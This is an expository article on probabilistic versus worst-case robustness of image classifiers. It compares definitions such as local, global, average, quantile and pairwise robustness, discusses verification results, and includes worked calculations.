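# Probabilistic robustness: requiring that most, rather than all, small changes to an input leave a model's prediction unchanged

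## Local and global worst-case robustness, and why neither is enough

A machine-learning model is probabilistically robust when most small changes to an input leave its prediction unchanged, with "most" measured under a stated probability distribution. This is weaker than the older requirement of worst-case robustness, under which no small change may alter the prediction. Researchers have worked on worst-case robustness for more than a decade, because image classifiers turned out to fail it easily and because companies want to use such classifiers in cars, aircraft and clinics. The argument for probabilistic robustness rests on the problems with worst-case robustness.

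A classifier F takes an input x and returns a label. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score.

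A perturbation δ is another list of 3,072 numbers, added to the image. We measure its size with a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of squares, and the maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single number. The radius ε is the largest size allowed. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. Colour values come in 256 levels, so each number may move up or down by at most eight levels, which people barely notice.

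If F labels a photograph "frog" but labels it "truck" after a perturbation within that radius, the altered photograph is an adversarial example. The usual way to find one is projected gradient descent, a search that starts from a random perturbation within the radius. It repeatedly nudges every number in the input in the direction that raises the network's error, then pulls back any number that has left the permitted range. If the search fails, an adversarial example may still exist within the radius.

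### One input, or all of them

Local robustness is the absence of adversarial examples around one chosen input. F is locally robust at x when

for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: F(x + δ) = F(x).

In local robustness, the input x stays fixed and only the perturbation varies. The prediction need not be correct. For example, a network that labels an image of a frog "truck", and still does so under every small perturbation, is locally robust at that image.

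Global robustness lets the input vary as well. F is globally robust when

for every x and every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: F(x) = F(x′).

The extra quantifier makes global robustness a different kind of requirement from local robustness. With x fixed, F(x) is a known constant, say "frog", and a single run of the network that returns "truck" on a perturbed image exposes a violation. Local robustness is therefore an ordinary safety property in the software-verification sense. Exposing a violation of global robustness takes two runs, on neighbouring images, that return different labels, because returning "truck" on some image is not a fault in itself. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a 2-safety property.

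Most verification tools can only check properties of a single run, so researchers use a technique from program analysis called the product construction. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) place two identical copies of the network side by side, with no connections between them, and treat the pair as one larger network that takes (x, x′) and returns (F(x), F(x′)). For CIFAR-10, the larger network has 6,144 input numbers. Global robustness of the original network then becomes a single-run property of the larger one, which requires the two halves of the output to agree whenever the two halves of the input lie within ε of each other. An existing verifier can search for a violation. *CertiFair* (2022) uses the same construction to check fairness, with two runs that differ in an attribute such as gender.

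Checking global robustness requires a much larger search than checking local robustness. A local check covers a small box around one image, while a global check covers the whole input space with a network of twice the size. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that the verifiers of 2017 could not check global robustness, but that later methods could. The later methods began with small networks. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, used networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on tables of personal data such as credit records.

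### Why no useful classifier is globally robust

Any classifier that uses more than one label violates global robustness, so faster computers would not make the definition satisfiable for such classifiers. If two inputs a and b have F(a) ≠ F(b), we can mark points along the straight line from a to b, including both ends, with each point at most ε from the next. The first point has the label F(a) and the last has F(b), so two neighbouring points somewhere along the line must have different labels. Since those points are within ε of each other, global robustness fails.

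The argument works for any positive ε. A smaller ε puts the marks closer together, but at least one neighbouring pair still lies on opposite sides of the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the result for every non-constant classifier on real-valued inputs. The input space must be connected, because if the inputs formed separate clusters more than ε apart, a classifier could give each cluster its own label and still be robust.

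Stored images are not quite connected, since colour values move in steps of 1/255, but this offers no escape at the usual radius. Any two CIFAR-10 images differ by at most 255 levels in each number, and a permitted perturbation covers eight, so 32 permitted steps lead from any image to any other. If one end is a frog and the other a truck, at least one of those steps changes the label. (Most of the images on the way are meaningless blends. The definition covers them all the same.)

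### Repairs that keep the worst case

One fix is to let the classifier decline to answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra class, ⊥, meaning "cannot certify", and requires only that two inputs within ε of each other receive the same label unless one of them is labeled ⊥. A strip of ⊥ then separates the other classes, so the line from a to b can pass from one class to another without violating the requirement.

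To build such a network, they bound how steep it is. Let y_i be the score of class i at input x, let j be the class with the highest score, and let K_i be an upper limit on how much the score of class i can change per unit of change in the input (a Lipschitz bound). Within a distance ε of x, the winning score can fall by at most K_j·ε and a rival score can rise by at most K_i·ε. So the network gets one more output,

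y_⊥ = the largest value, over all rivals i, of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε.

If y_j still exceeds y_⊥, no other class can score higher anywhere in the ball, and the prediction is locally robust. Otherwise the network outputs ⊥. A network built this way for radius ε/2 is globally robust, in the amended sense, for radius ε, because the midpoint of two inputs at most ε apart lies within ε/2 of both. If both inputs have certified labels, those labels must match the label at the midpoint, and therefore each other.

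The other repair exempts inputs on which the network is unsure. Athavale and colleagues call a network's highest class probability its confidence, and require equal labels only for close pairs in which at least one member has confidence above a threshold κ. At a decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can have more than half, and any κ of one half or more exempts the boundary. Confidence must still not exceed κ until the input is at least ε away from the boundary. On a network trained to predict credit risk, their verifier found violations for κ below 0.7 and proved robustness for κ above 0.75, even at the larger radii they tried. For three other small networks, it proved robustness at every κ above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

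Both repairs work, but a network can satisfy them trivially by always outputting ⊥ or by never being confident. Networks should therefore be judged by the share of realistic inputs that receive an answer that is both correct and certified. Leino and colleagues reached 63% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that ordinary networks read almost perfectly. This was the best result at the time, but more than a third of the digits were still misread or uncertified.

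### What exact verification can reach

Most of the field instead verified local robustness, one image at a time. Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves the property or produces a counterexample. The difficulty comes from the network's units, most commonly ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input keeps the same sign throughout the box around x, the unit behaves like a linear function there. If the sign can change, the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately, and k such units can produce up to 2^k cases. Modern tools compute bounds for many cases at once and split them only where the bounds are too loose.

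No known method avoids the blow-up in general. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set from the field's annual competition that shows why. The test set turns logical formulas of a type called 3-SAT into networks with one hidden layer, so that a network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and no known algorithm is. Worst-case hardness doesn't reliably predict how hard individual cases are, however, and four of the entrants solved all 100 of these instances.

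The competition gives a fair picture of the present reach. One of its benchmarks comes from networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. The organisers' table for CIFAR-10 reports what α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, achieved on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network and radius | Correct | Correct and certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, ε = 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
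| Wide CNN-7, ε = 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7, ε = 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7, ε = 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8/255 the verifier settles nearly every image, so it is hardly the bottleneck any more. The problem is that the networks are weak. A network that classifies 57% of ten-class photographs correctly is too inaccurate to deploy, and it is certified robust on barely a third of the images. At 2/255 the networks are better, but the verifier runs out of time more often, particularly on the wider network.

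Network size alone does not determine whether verification succeeds. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances on VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of those perturbations change only a single pixel. On two small vision transformers at ε = 1/255, it settled 123 of 200. A rival tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it was penalized for wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and this benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof because it leaves out almost every image with a known adversarial example. "Exact" verification is always subject to bugs and rounding errors. Another strong entrant, NeuralSAT, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

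Global properties have only begun to appear in this area. The competition's old specification language could not express a property that involves several applications of one network, but its 2026 successor can.

### What a local verdict leaves out

Even if verification took no time or compute, proving local robustness at a thousand photographs would cover only a small box around each one. Mangal and colleagues complain that there is no principled guidance on which inputs to check, so people pick them ad hoc. In an example from Izza and Marques-Silva, a linear classifier fitted to five training points on a line has its threshold at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so all five points are locally robust for any radius below about 0.0054, but an input at the threshold is not robust for any radius.

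They conclude that competition results which declare networks robust are "necessarily incorrect". That goes too far, because a proof of local robustness at a particular photograph remains true even if the network is fragile at other points. The error would be to treat a list of such proofs as showing that the network as a whole is robust. That conclusion would also require knowing how the photographs were chosen and what other inputs the network will receive in use, and the definition of local robustness specifies neither.

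The verdict is also coarse. For an image with no values near pure black or pure white, a radius of 8/255 permits 17 settings for each of 3,072 numbers, which makes about 10^3780 perturbed images. The image counts as not robust whether one of these changes the label or half of them do, and in either case the verifier returns a single counterexample. For the first 8/255 network in the table, subtracting the certified and undecided images from the correct ones leaves about a fifth of the test set. The network labels these images correctly, but each has an adversarial example. Certified accuracy does not show whether almost all perturbations of these images change the label or only a few do.

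Whether a yes-or-no verdict is enough depends on where perturbations come from. An attacker who picks δ needs only one bad perturbation, so that verdict is appropriate. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which concerns changes that nobody picks to fool the network, such as blur, rain, changes of brightness and transmission errors. Mangal and colleagues argue that in such settings a failure on a very unlikely perturbation may be acceptable, which makes local robustness too strong as well as too weak.

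A general claim that a classifier is robust covers all inputs x and all perturbations δ of each input. Either "all" can be relaxed to "most" while the other stays strict, or both can be relaxed together. Mangal and colleagues relaxed both, requiring stable outputs for most pairs of nearby inputs drawn from one input distribution. Worst-case definitions need no probability distribution, but relaxing "all perturbations" requires choosing a perturbation distribution r, and relaxing "all inputs" requires choosing an input distribution D.

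## Definitions that replace "all" with "most"

Definitions of probabilistic robustness differ mainly in what they treat as random: the perturbation, the input, both, or a pair of inputs drawn together. The choice of definition can change which of two networks ranks as more robust.

### Random perturbations of one input

The narrowest definition keeps the input fixed. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, stopped asking whether a bad perturbation exists and asked how likely one is. With r as the perturbation distribution, the failure probability of the classifier F at x is

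p(x) = Pr_{δ∼r}[F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)].

A common choice of r makes all perturbations within the radius ε equally likely. The input counts as robust if p(x) ≤ ρ, where ρ is a tolerance the user picks. At ρ = 0.001, up to one in a thousand of these perturbations may change the label, regardless of which ones they are.

The framework covers more than noise on photographs. It requires a region of inputs, a probability distribution over that region, and a function whose value is at least zero whenever something bad happens. One example is a network that picks one of five steering commands to keep an unmanned aircraft clear of another aircraft. In this example, the region is a set of positions, headings and speeds, and the failure probability is the chance that the network breaks a stated safety rule on a randomly chosen encounter.

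Webb and colleagues treat a failure probability p(x) of exactly zero as equivalent to passing formal verification. This is correct as long as r can produce perturbations in every part of the ball around x. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so if one perturbation gives a rival class a strictly higher score, all perturbations close enough to it do too, and together they have positive probability. A failure probability of zero therefore rules out every failure in the ball except exact ties between scores. But if r only changes brightness, p(x) can be zero however many adversarial examples alter the image in other ways.

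### The average over inputs

A failure probability at one photograph has the same gap as a proof of local robustness at one photograph, since it gives no information about the others. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, therefore averaged over the input distribution D. Their "total statistical robustness metric" is

E_{(x,y)∼D}[ Pr_{δ∼r}[F(x + δ) ≠ y] ],

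where E denotes the average and y is the true label of x. One minus this number is the average probabilistic robustness. It is a single probability in disguise: pick a photograph at random, perturb it once at random, and see whether the network gets it right. A tester can therefore estimate it with one perturbation per photograph.

Wang and colleagues defend average robustness with a medical example. Scanners differ between hospitals and add random noise. One network is adversarially robust on 80% of scans, but noise often fools it on the other 20%. Another withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is adversarially robust on far fewer scans. They prefer the second network, which seems sensible for random noise, but only if noise fools the first network often enough. If noise fools the first network at a rate q on the other 20% of scans, its average robustness is 1 − 0.2q, which is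 below 95% only when q exceeds 25%.

It also depends on how the second network's failures are spread. Its average failure rate of 5% could mean that every patient has a one-in-twenty risk of misdiagnosis on each scan, or that the same one patient in twenty is misdiagnosed on every scan.

### Own prediction or true label

Wang and colleagues compare the perturbed prediction with the true label y, whereas Webb and colleagues compared it with F(x), the model's prediction on the original input. Wang and colleagues switched because a network that always gives the same answer never changes its prediction. A classifier that labels every photograph "frog" has p(x) = 0 everywhere and scores 100% against its own predictions, but it scores 10% against the true labels on CIFAR-10.

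Still, the model's own prediction is sometimes the better reference. It needs no labels, so engineers can monitor robustness on unannotated images, and it separates instability from plain error. Ideally, the reference would be the true label of the perturbed image, because if a perturbation turned a handwritten 3 into an 8, the right answer would be "8". Wang and colleagues list this version but set it aside because those labels usually don't exist. Using y instead assumes that the perturbations are too small to change what the picture shows.

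Authors sometimes confuse robustness measured against the true label y with robustness measured against F(x), the network's prediction on the original input. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) credits its definition of total statistical robustness to Wang and colleagues but writes F(x) where they have y. The two averages can differ only through inputs that the network misclassifies before any perturbation, so the gap is at most the ordinary error rate, which is six points for a network with 94% accuracy. Readers of a published score need to know which reference its author used.

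### A threshold at each input

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, keep the failure probability of each input separate for one step longer. They compare it with the tolerance first and then count the inputs that pass:

ProbAcc(ρ) = Pr_{(x,y)∼D}[ Pr_{δ∼r}[F(x + δ) ≠ y] ≤ ρ ].

Quantile accuracy, written ProbAcc, is the share of inputs that keep the correct label under most perturbations. A ProbAcc(0.01) of 88% means that 88% of inputs keep the correct label under at least 99% of perturbations. The remaining 12% fail under more than 1% of perturbations, and some may fail under all of them. Estimating quantile accuracy takes more work than estimating average accuracy, because a tester has to perturb each input many times to determine whether its failure rate exceeds the threshold.

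Robey and colleagues tested various CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations drawn uniformly from within 8/255 in the maximum norm. The table compares an ordinarily trained network with an adversarially trained one, which learned from the worst perturbation that projected gradient descent could find for each example.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 94.38% | 84.38% |
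| Average under random perturbations | 91.31% | 84.15% |
| ProbAcc(0.1) | 86.35% | 83.18% |
| ProbAcc(0.05) | 84.20% | 82.90% |
| ProbAcc(0.01) | 79.17% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 1.25% | 47.07% |

The ordinary network is seven points ahead on the average and still ahead at a tolerance of 5%, but it falls behind at 1%. The choice of network for noisy images therefore depends on the tolerance, and the measurements can't determine which tolerance is right.

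A threshold is also a cliff. At ρ = 0.01, an input with a failure probability of 0.0099 counts in full and one with 0.0101 counts for nothing. A smoother option, which Zhao lists among the alternatives to the plain average, is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. If a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0, CVaR at x works out as

min(1, p(x)/ρ).

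The conditional value at risk (CVaR) rises in proportion to the failure probability p(x) until p(x) reaches the tolerance ρ, then stays at 1. CVaR is never smaller than the thresholded loss, so a low CVaR guarantees a high quantile accuracy.

For graded losses, such as a penalty that grows with the network's confidence in the wrong class, Robey and colleagues use the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of perturbations. As ρ shrinks, this value rises or stays the same, but it never exceeds the worst-case loss.

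### The worst case, for most inputs

The relaxation can also fall entirely on the inputs. The perturbation keeps its "all", and the requirement becomes

Pr_{x∼D}[ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: F(x + δ) = F(x) ] ≥ 1 − η,

where η is the share of inputs that may have an adversarial example. This suits an attacker who can alter an image at will but has no say in which image comes up. The definition needs no perturbation distribution at all, so nobody can get r wrong.

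When the true label is the reference, certified accuracy is a lower limit on this share of inputs because it counts only the proven cases. Adversarial accuracy is an upper limit because it also counts inputs on which the attack merely failed. For the first 8/255 network in the 2026 verification competition, the certified share is 35.49%, and counting the undecided images as robust raises it only to 36.83%. The 47.07% for the adversarially trained network in the table above is only an upper limit.

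D can also be limited to one class of inputs. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) computes a separate probability for each class, with both the image and the perturbation random. It counts a perturbation as harmless if the network's score for that class changes by less than a set amount, 0.07 in the paper's experiment. This measures the stability of the score, so the predicted label can still change if the class was only slightly ahead. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on a hundred images per class, the estimated probability that a perturbation is harmless ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

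I would not conclude from this that the network is most robust on airplanes. For that class, Levy and colleagues focused on photographs of one type of aircraft, the Airbus A320, a much narrower D than "cats". Their error margin was also large, at five percentage points, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst classes.

### Two populations with the same average

Suppose a network correctly labels every unperturbed input in two sets of 100 equally likely inputs, so the choice of reference label makes no difference. In the first set, every input has a failure probability of 0.01. In the second, 99 inputs have a failure probability of 0 and one has a failure probability of 1.

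| Measure | 100 inputs with p = 0.01 | 99 inputs with p = 0, one with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probabilistic robustness | 99% | 99% |
| ProbAcc(0.001) | 0% | 99% |
| ProbAcc(0.05) | 100% | 99% |
| Average CVaR at ρ = 0.05 (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Inputs without an adversarial example | 0% | 99% |
| Largest failure probability | 0.01 | 1 |

Under quantile accuracy, the first population scores higher than the second at a tolerance of 5% but far lower at 0.1%. CVaR ranks the second population higher even at 5%, because it also penalizes failures below the threshold.

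Which population is safer depends on what the system around the network can do. If the perturbation is fresh sensor noise on every frame, the system can take five frames and use the majority prediction. In the first population, the vote fails only if at least three of the five frames fail, which happens about once in 100,000 tries. In the second population, voting doesn't help because the bad input fails on every frame. If an attacker picks the perturbation, the second population is safer, because the attacker can cause a failure on only one of its inputs, compared with all 100 in the first.

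### What follows from what

Assuming one reference label throughout, the worst-case definitions imply the probabilistic ones. If no adversarial example lies within ε of x, then p(x) = 0 for every r that stays within that radius. So if a share 1 − η of inputs has no adversarial example, average robustness and quantile accuracy are both at least 1 − η, at every tolerance and for every such r. The converse is false, because in the first population every input has an adversarial example, yet ProbAcc(0.05) is 100%.

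The average and the quantile measure constrain each other, loosely. Let a be the average failure probability. Then

share of inputs with p(x) > ρ ≤ a/ρ,

because if a larger share failed at a rate above ρ, those inputs alone would push the average past a. This is Markov's inequality. An average of 0.01 guarantees that at most 20% of inputs fail more than 5% of the time. For any tolerance below 0.01 it guarantees nothing, and in the first population all 100 inputs do exceed such a tolerance. The bound is often far from tight. The ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 table has an average failure probability of 8.69%, so up to 87% of its inputs could exceed ρ = 0.1, but only about 14% did.

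In the other direction,

average robustness ≥ (1 − ρ) · ProbAcc(ρ).

The adversarially trained network's 82.32% at ρ = 0.01 therefore guarantees an average of at least 81.5%, and the measured average was 84.15%. A high quantile accuracy at a small tolerance guarantees a high average. The reverse bound is less useful, because the average must be extremely high before it guarantees anything about quantile accuracy at a small tolerance.

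The average failure probability guarantees little about any particular input. If the average is a, an input that makes up a share m of D can have a failure probability as high as a/m, or 1 if that is smaller. With 100 equally likely inputs and an average of 0.01, this limit is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so one input can fail every time, as one does in the second population. If a system receives a million different inputs, an average of 0.01 allows ten thousand of them to fail every time.

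### Pairs of inputs

The oldest definition with "probabilistic robustness" in its name doesn't use a perturbation distribution. Mangal and colleagues draw two inputs x and x′ independently from D and look only at pairs that happen to be close. Write f(x) for the list of scores that the network computes before it picks a label, and k for a limit on how steeply those scores may change. The network must satisfy

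Pr_{x,x′∼D}[ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖ given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − η.

η is the share of close pairs on which the scores may change by more than k times the distance between the inputs. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, calls this property probabilistic Lipschitzness. With η = 0 and no limit on the distance between the inputs, it becomes ordinary Lipschitz continuity with constant k on the inputs that D can produce. Limiting how fast the scores change does not guarantee a stable label, because where two classes have nearly equal scores, a small change within this limit can swap their order.

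Mangal and colleagues present the definition as a middle way between local robustness, which they find both too strong and too weak, and global robustness, which covers every input but which they find too strong for practical networks. They attribute part of the difficulty with global robustness to training, which follows the slope of an error measure and is poorly suited to enforcing a strict logical constraint. (Leino and colleagues later trained networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, but lost some accuracy.) In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso hypothesize more generally that correctness properties of neural networks need to be probabilistic to capture what correctness means in practice.

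I think the diagnosis is right, but "between" is misleading if it suggests a ranking by strength. Global Lipschitz continuity implies probabilistic Lipschitzness, but probabilistic Lipschitzness neither implies local robustness at a given photograph nor follows from it. A network can be probabilistically Lipschitz and still fail at that photograph, since one photograph has almost no probability under D, and a network that is locally robust there can be highly unstable everywhere else.

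The bigger problem is that the two inputs must be close. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Two such numbers lie within 8/255 of each other about 6% of the time, so the probability that two images are that close in every number is about 10^−3715. Real images are much more regular, but even if only 30 numbers varied independently, the probability would be about 10^−36. No data set contains enough pairs for a tester to expect to find a close one by drawing natural photographs at random.

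The conditional probability is still well defined, but it weights each input by how likely a second draw is to land near it. For example, a road camera might deliver a nearly identical black frame 1% of the time, because of dark nights or a covered lens, while all its other frames differ from one another. Two independent draws are both black once in 10,000 tries, which is far more often than two daylight frames match, so almost every close pair is a pair of black frames. A network that is stable on black frames therefore meets the requirement, however it behaves in daylight.

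The condition also fails to capture the ordinary perturbations people worry about, such as noise, blur or a change of light on the same scene, because two independent draws from D almost never show the same scene. To test for these, a tester should draw x from D and δ from r, as Wang and colleagues do. If we replace the slope condition with a requirement that both inputs get the same label, the pairwise definition becomes the same kind of average as theirs. The difference is that the inputs come from a version of D that gives more weight to crowded regions, and each perturbation leads from x to another natural input nearby.

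The objection is much weaker when a model has few inputs. Two draws of five independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 agree to within 8/255 in every position about once in a million tries, and a computer can easily make that many. The objection also has less force for images, because Mangal and colleagues represent D by a generative model instead of stored photographs. This second network turns a handful of random numbers into an image, and nearby random numbers usually give nearby images. The checking algorithm then searches the space of those random numbers region by region. How far the result applies to real images depends on how well the generative model copies them, and a generator trained on clean images won't produce sensor noise.

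### Requirements on several runs at once

Like global robustness, Mangal and colleagues' property takes two runs of the network to evaluate, but it also involves a probability. Computer scientists call such properties probabilistic hyperproperties. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) defines a probabilistic hyperproperty as a requirement that relates the probabilities of events in independent runs of a system.

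Their leading example comes from computer security. A program has two threads, and a scheduler tosses a fair coin at each step to decide which one moves. The first thread counts a secret number h down to zero and then writes 2 to a public variable. The second writes 1 to the same variable. The final value is 1 only if the first thread completes all its steps before the second moves. With h = 0 the first thread needs two steps, so this happens with probability 1/4. With h = 5 it needs twelve, and the probability falls to 1/4096. Either value can appear whatever the secret is, so no single run or pair of runs exposes a leak. But someone who runs the program many times and counts the 1s can estimate h. The program therefore violates probabilistic noninterference, which requires the public outcomes to have the same probabilities for every secret.

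A single pair of neighbouring images that the model labels differently refutes global robustness, but it doesn't refute a requirement that 99% of pairs agree. A tester who samples pairs can only estimate how often they disagree, so any conclusion about the 99% requirement is statistical.

Whether a robustness definition belongs to this family depends partly on the reference label. Average robustness against the network's own prediction compares F(x + δ) with F(x), which takes two runs of the network per sample when x is random. Measured against the true label, it needs only one run, on x + δ, and is an ordinary probability of error. Quantile accuracy is more complicated because it contains a probability over perturbations inside a probability over inputs.

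Several formal languages can express such definitions. In PCTL\*, a standard language for probabilistic systems, each probability refers to a single unnamed random run. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) uses a richer language, HyperPCTL\*, which names each random run so that a formula can compare runs, and proves that some HyperPCTL\* formulas have no equivalent in PCTL\*. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) extends the approach to real-valued signals, with nested probabilities, and applies it to the sensitivity of powertrain controllers, which is close to a robustness question. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) adds conditional probabilities, which the pairwise definition depends on.

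For image classifiers, the benefit so far is precise notation more than working tools. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's exact algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states of a finite Markov chain, a system that moves at random among a fixed set of states. Modeling a random choice from all possible CIFAR-10 images would require at least one state per image, or about 10^7398 states.

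## How a tiny failure probability can coexist with a nearby adversarial example

An input can have a failure probability of about one in sixty million and still have an adversarial example at 6% of the permitted radius. Real networks show a similar gap. The ordinarily trained network of Robey and colleagues was 91% accurate under random perturbations and 1.25% accurate under attack. A linear classifier is simple enough to work out by hand and shows where the gap comes from.

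### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

A linear classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score, and returns "frog" if the score is positive and "truck" otherwise. Suppose all the weights have the same size and their squares add up to 1, so each weight is plus or minus 1/√3072, or about 0.018. An image with a score of 0.1 has a margin of 0.1, because a perturbation changes its label once it lowers the score by that amount.

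The worst perturbation within ε = 8/255 moves every number by the full 8/255, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by 0.018 × 0.0314, or about 0.00057. That is tiny, but all 3,072 moves push the same way:

largest shift = ε · (sum of the absolute weights) = ε√d = 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74,

where d = 3,072 is the number of inputs.

Now draw each number's change at random, uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. A uniform variable on this interval has variance ε²/3, and since the squared weights add up to 1, the variance of the total shift is also ε²/3:

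standard deviation of a random shift = ε/√3 ≈ 0.018.

The worst shift is √(3d) times larger, which for d = 3,072 is exactly 96.

A sum of 3,072 small independent terms closely follows a normal distribution. A margin of 0.1 is 5.52 standard deviations, and a normal variable falls at least that far below its mean with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. (For uniform noise, the probability of a shift of at least k standard deviations in one direction is at most exp(−k²/2), even without the normal approximation. Here that bound is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the failure probability is still tiny.) The table repeats the calculation for other margins.

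| Margin | Share of the radius that the nearest adversarial example uses | Failure probability p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.87 | 50% | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |
| above 1.74 | none within the radius | 0 |

For the image with a margin of 0.1, the nearest adversarial example changes each number by 0.0018, which is less than half a colour level. Stored images can only change by whole levels, but changing 1,414 of the 3,072 numbers by one level each, in the right directions, has the same effect. Only about one in 60 million random perturbations of up to eight levels causes a failure.

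The two requirements therefore involve very different margins. At a tolerance of ρ = 0.01, an input counts as robust once its margin exceeds about 0.042. To have no adversarial example within the same radius, it needs a margin of 1.74, 41 times as much. Robey and colleagues use this kind of gap to prove that, in some high-dimensional problems, requiring probabilistic robustness does not reduce accuracy.

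The size of the gap depends on how the classifier's weights are spread across the input. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that, in the maximum norm, the distance from an input to a flat boundary is the input's margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights point in a random direction, the ratio between the worst and the typical shift drops from 96 to about 77. If the classifier uses only one of the 3,072 input numbers, the ratio drops to √3. For that classifier, an input with a margin of 0.02 still has an adversarial example, but about 18% of random perturbations change its label, so a handful of random trials would expose the problem.

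### Do networks behave like this?

The same reasoning works for a neural network's curved decision boundary if the boundary is roughly flat near the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this for the Euclidean norm in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the boundary curves little enough, the distance to it in a random direction is, with high probability, around √d times the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For photographs in the ImageNet dataset, √d is about 400.

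They also covered perturbations that are partly random and partly chosen. If an attacker can freely combine m randomly drawn directions in a d-dimensional input space, the smallest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker would need. With a random 1% of the dimensions, it is only about ten times as long, which may still be too small to see. In one demonstration, the attacker could only combine shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which left about one dimension in 228. The result looked identical to the original photograph, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

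Fawzi and colleagues checked the √(d/m) rule on four image networks with 1,000 inputs each. At m = d/100, the measured distances exceeded the prediction by an average of 4% for VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, and 10% for a small CIFAR-10 network. Their theorem requires a flatter boundary as m shrinks. For one network, the curvature they estimated from two-dimensional slices met this condition down to m = d/1000, which does not reach the purely random case of m = 1.

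Franceschi and colleagues studied that case by measuring how large uniform noise had to be before 1.5% of noisy copies changed label. They fitted the √d rule's single constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. With the same constant, the rule predicted how much noise VGG-19 tolerates on 200 ImageNet photographs, across a range of norms. The rule also explains why most photographs keep their label after compression to 3 bits, because rounding errors behave much like uniform noise, and networks tolerate a lot of uniform noise.

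### Reading the distance to the boundary off an error rate

Gaussian noise makes the relation between random and worst-case perturbations especially simple. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the fact that, if the boundary is flat, μ determines how far away it is:

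distance from x to the boundary = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The formula does not include the number of inputs d, but the typical length of the noise, σ√d, grows with it. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. With only three inputs, typical noise would have length 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than most noisy copies.

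Ford and colleagues tested the formula on ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. For each test image they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies failed, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most images lay close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

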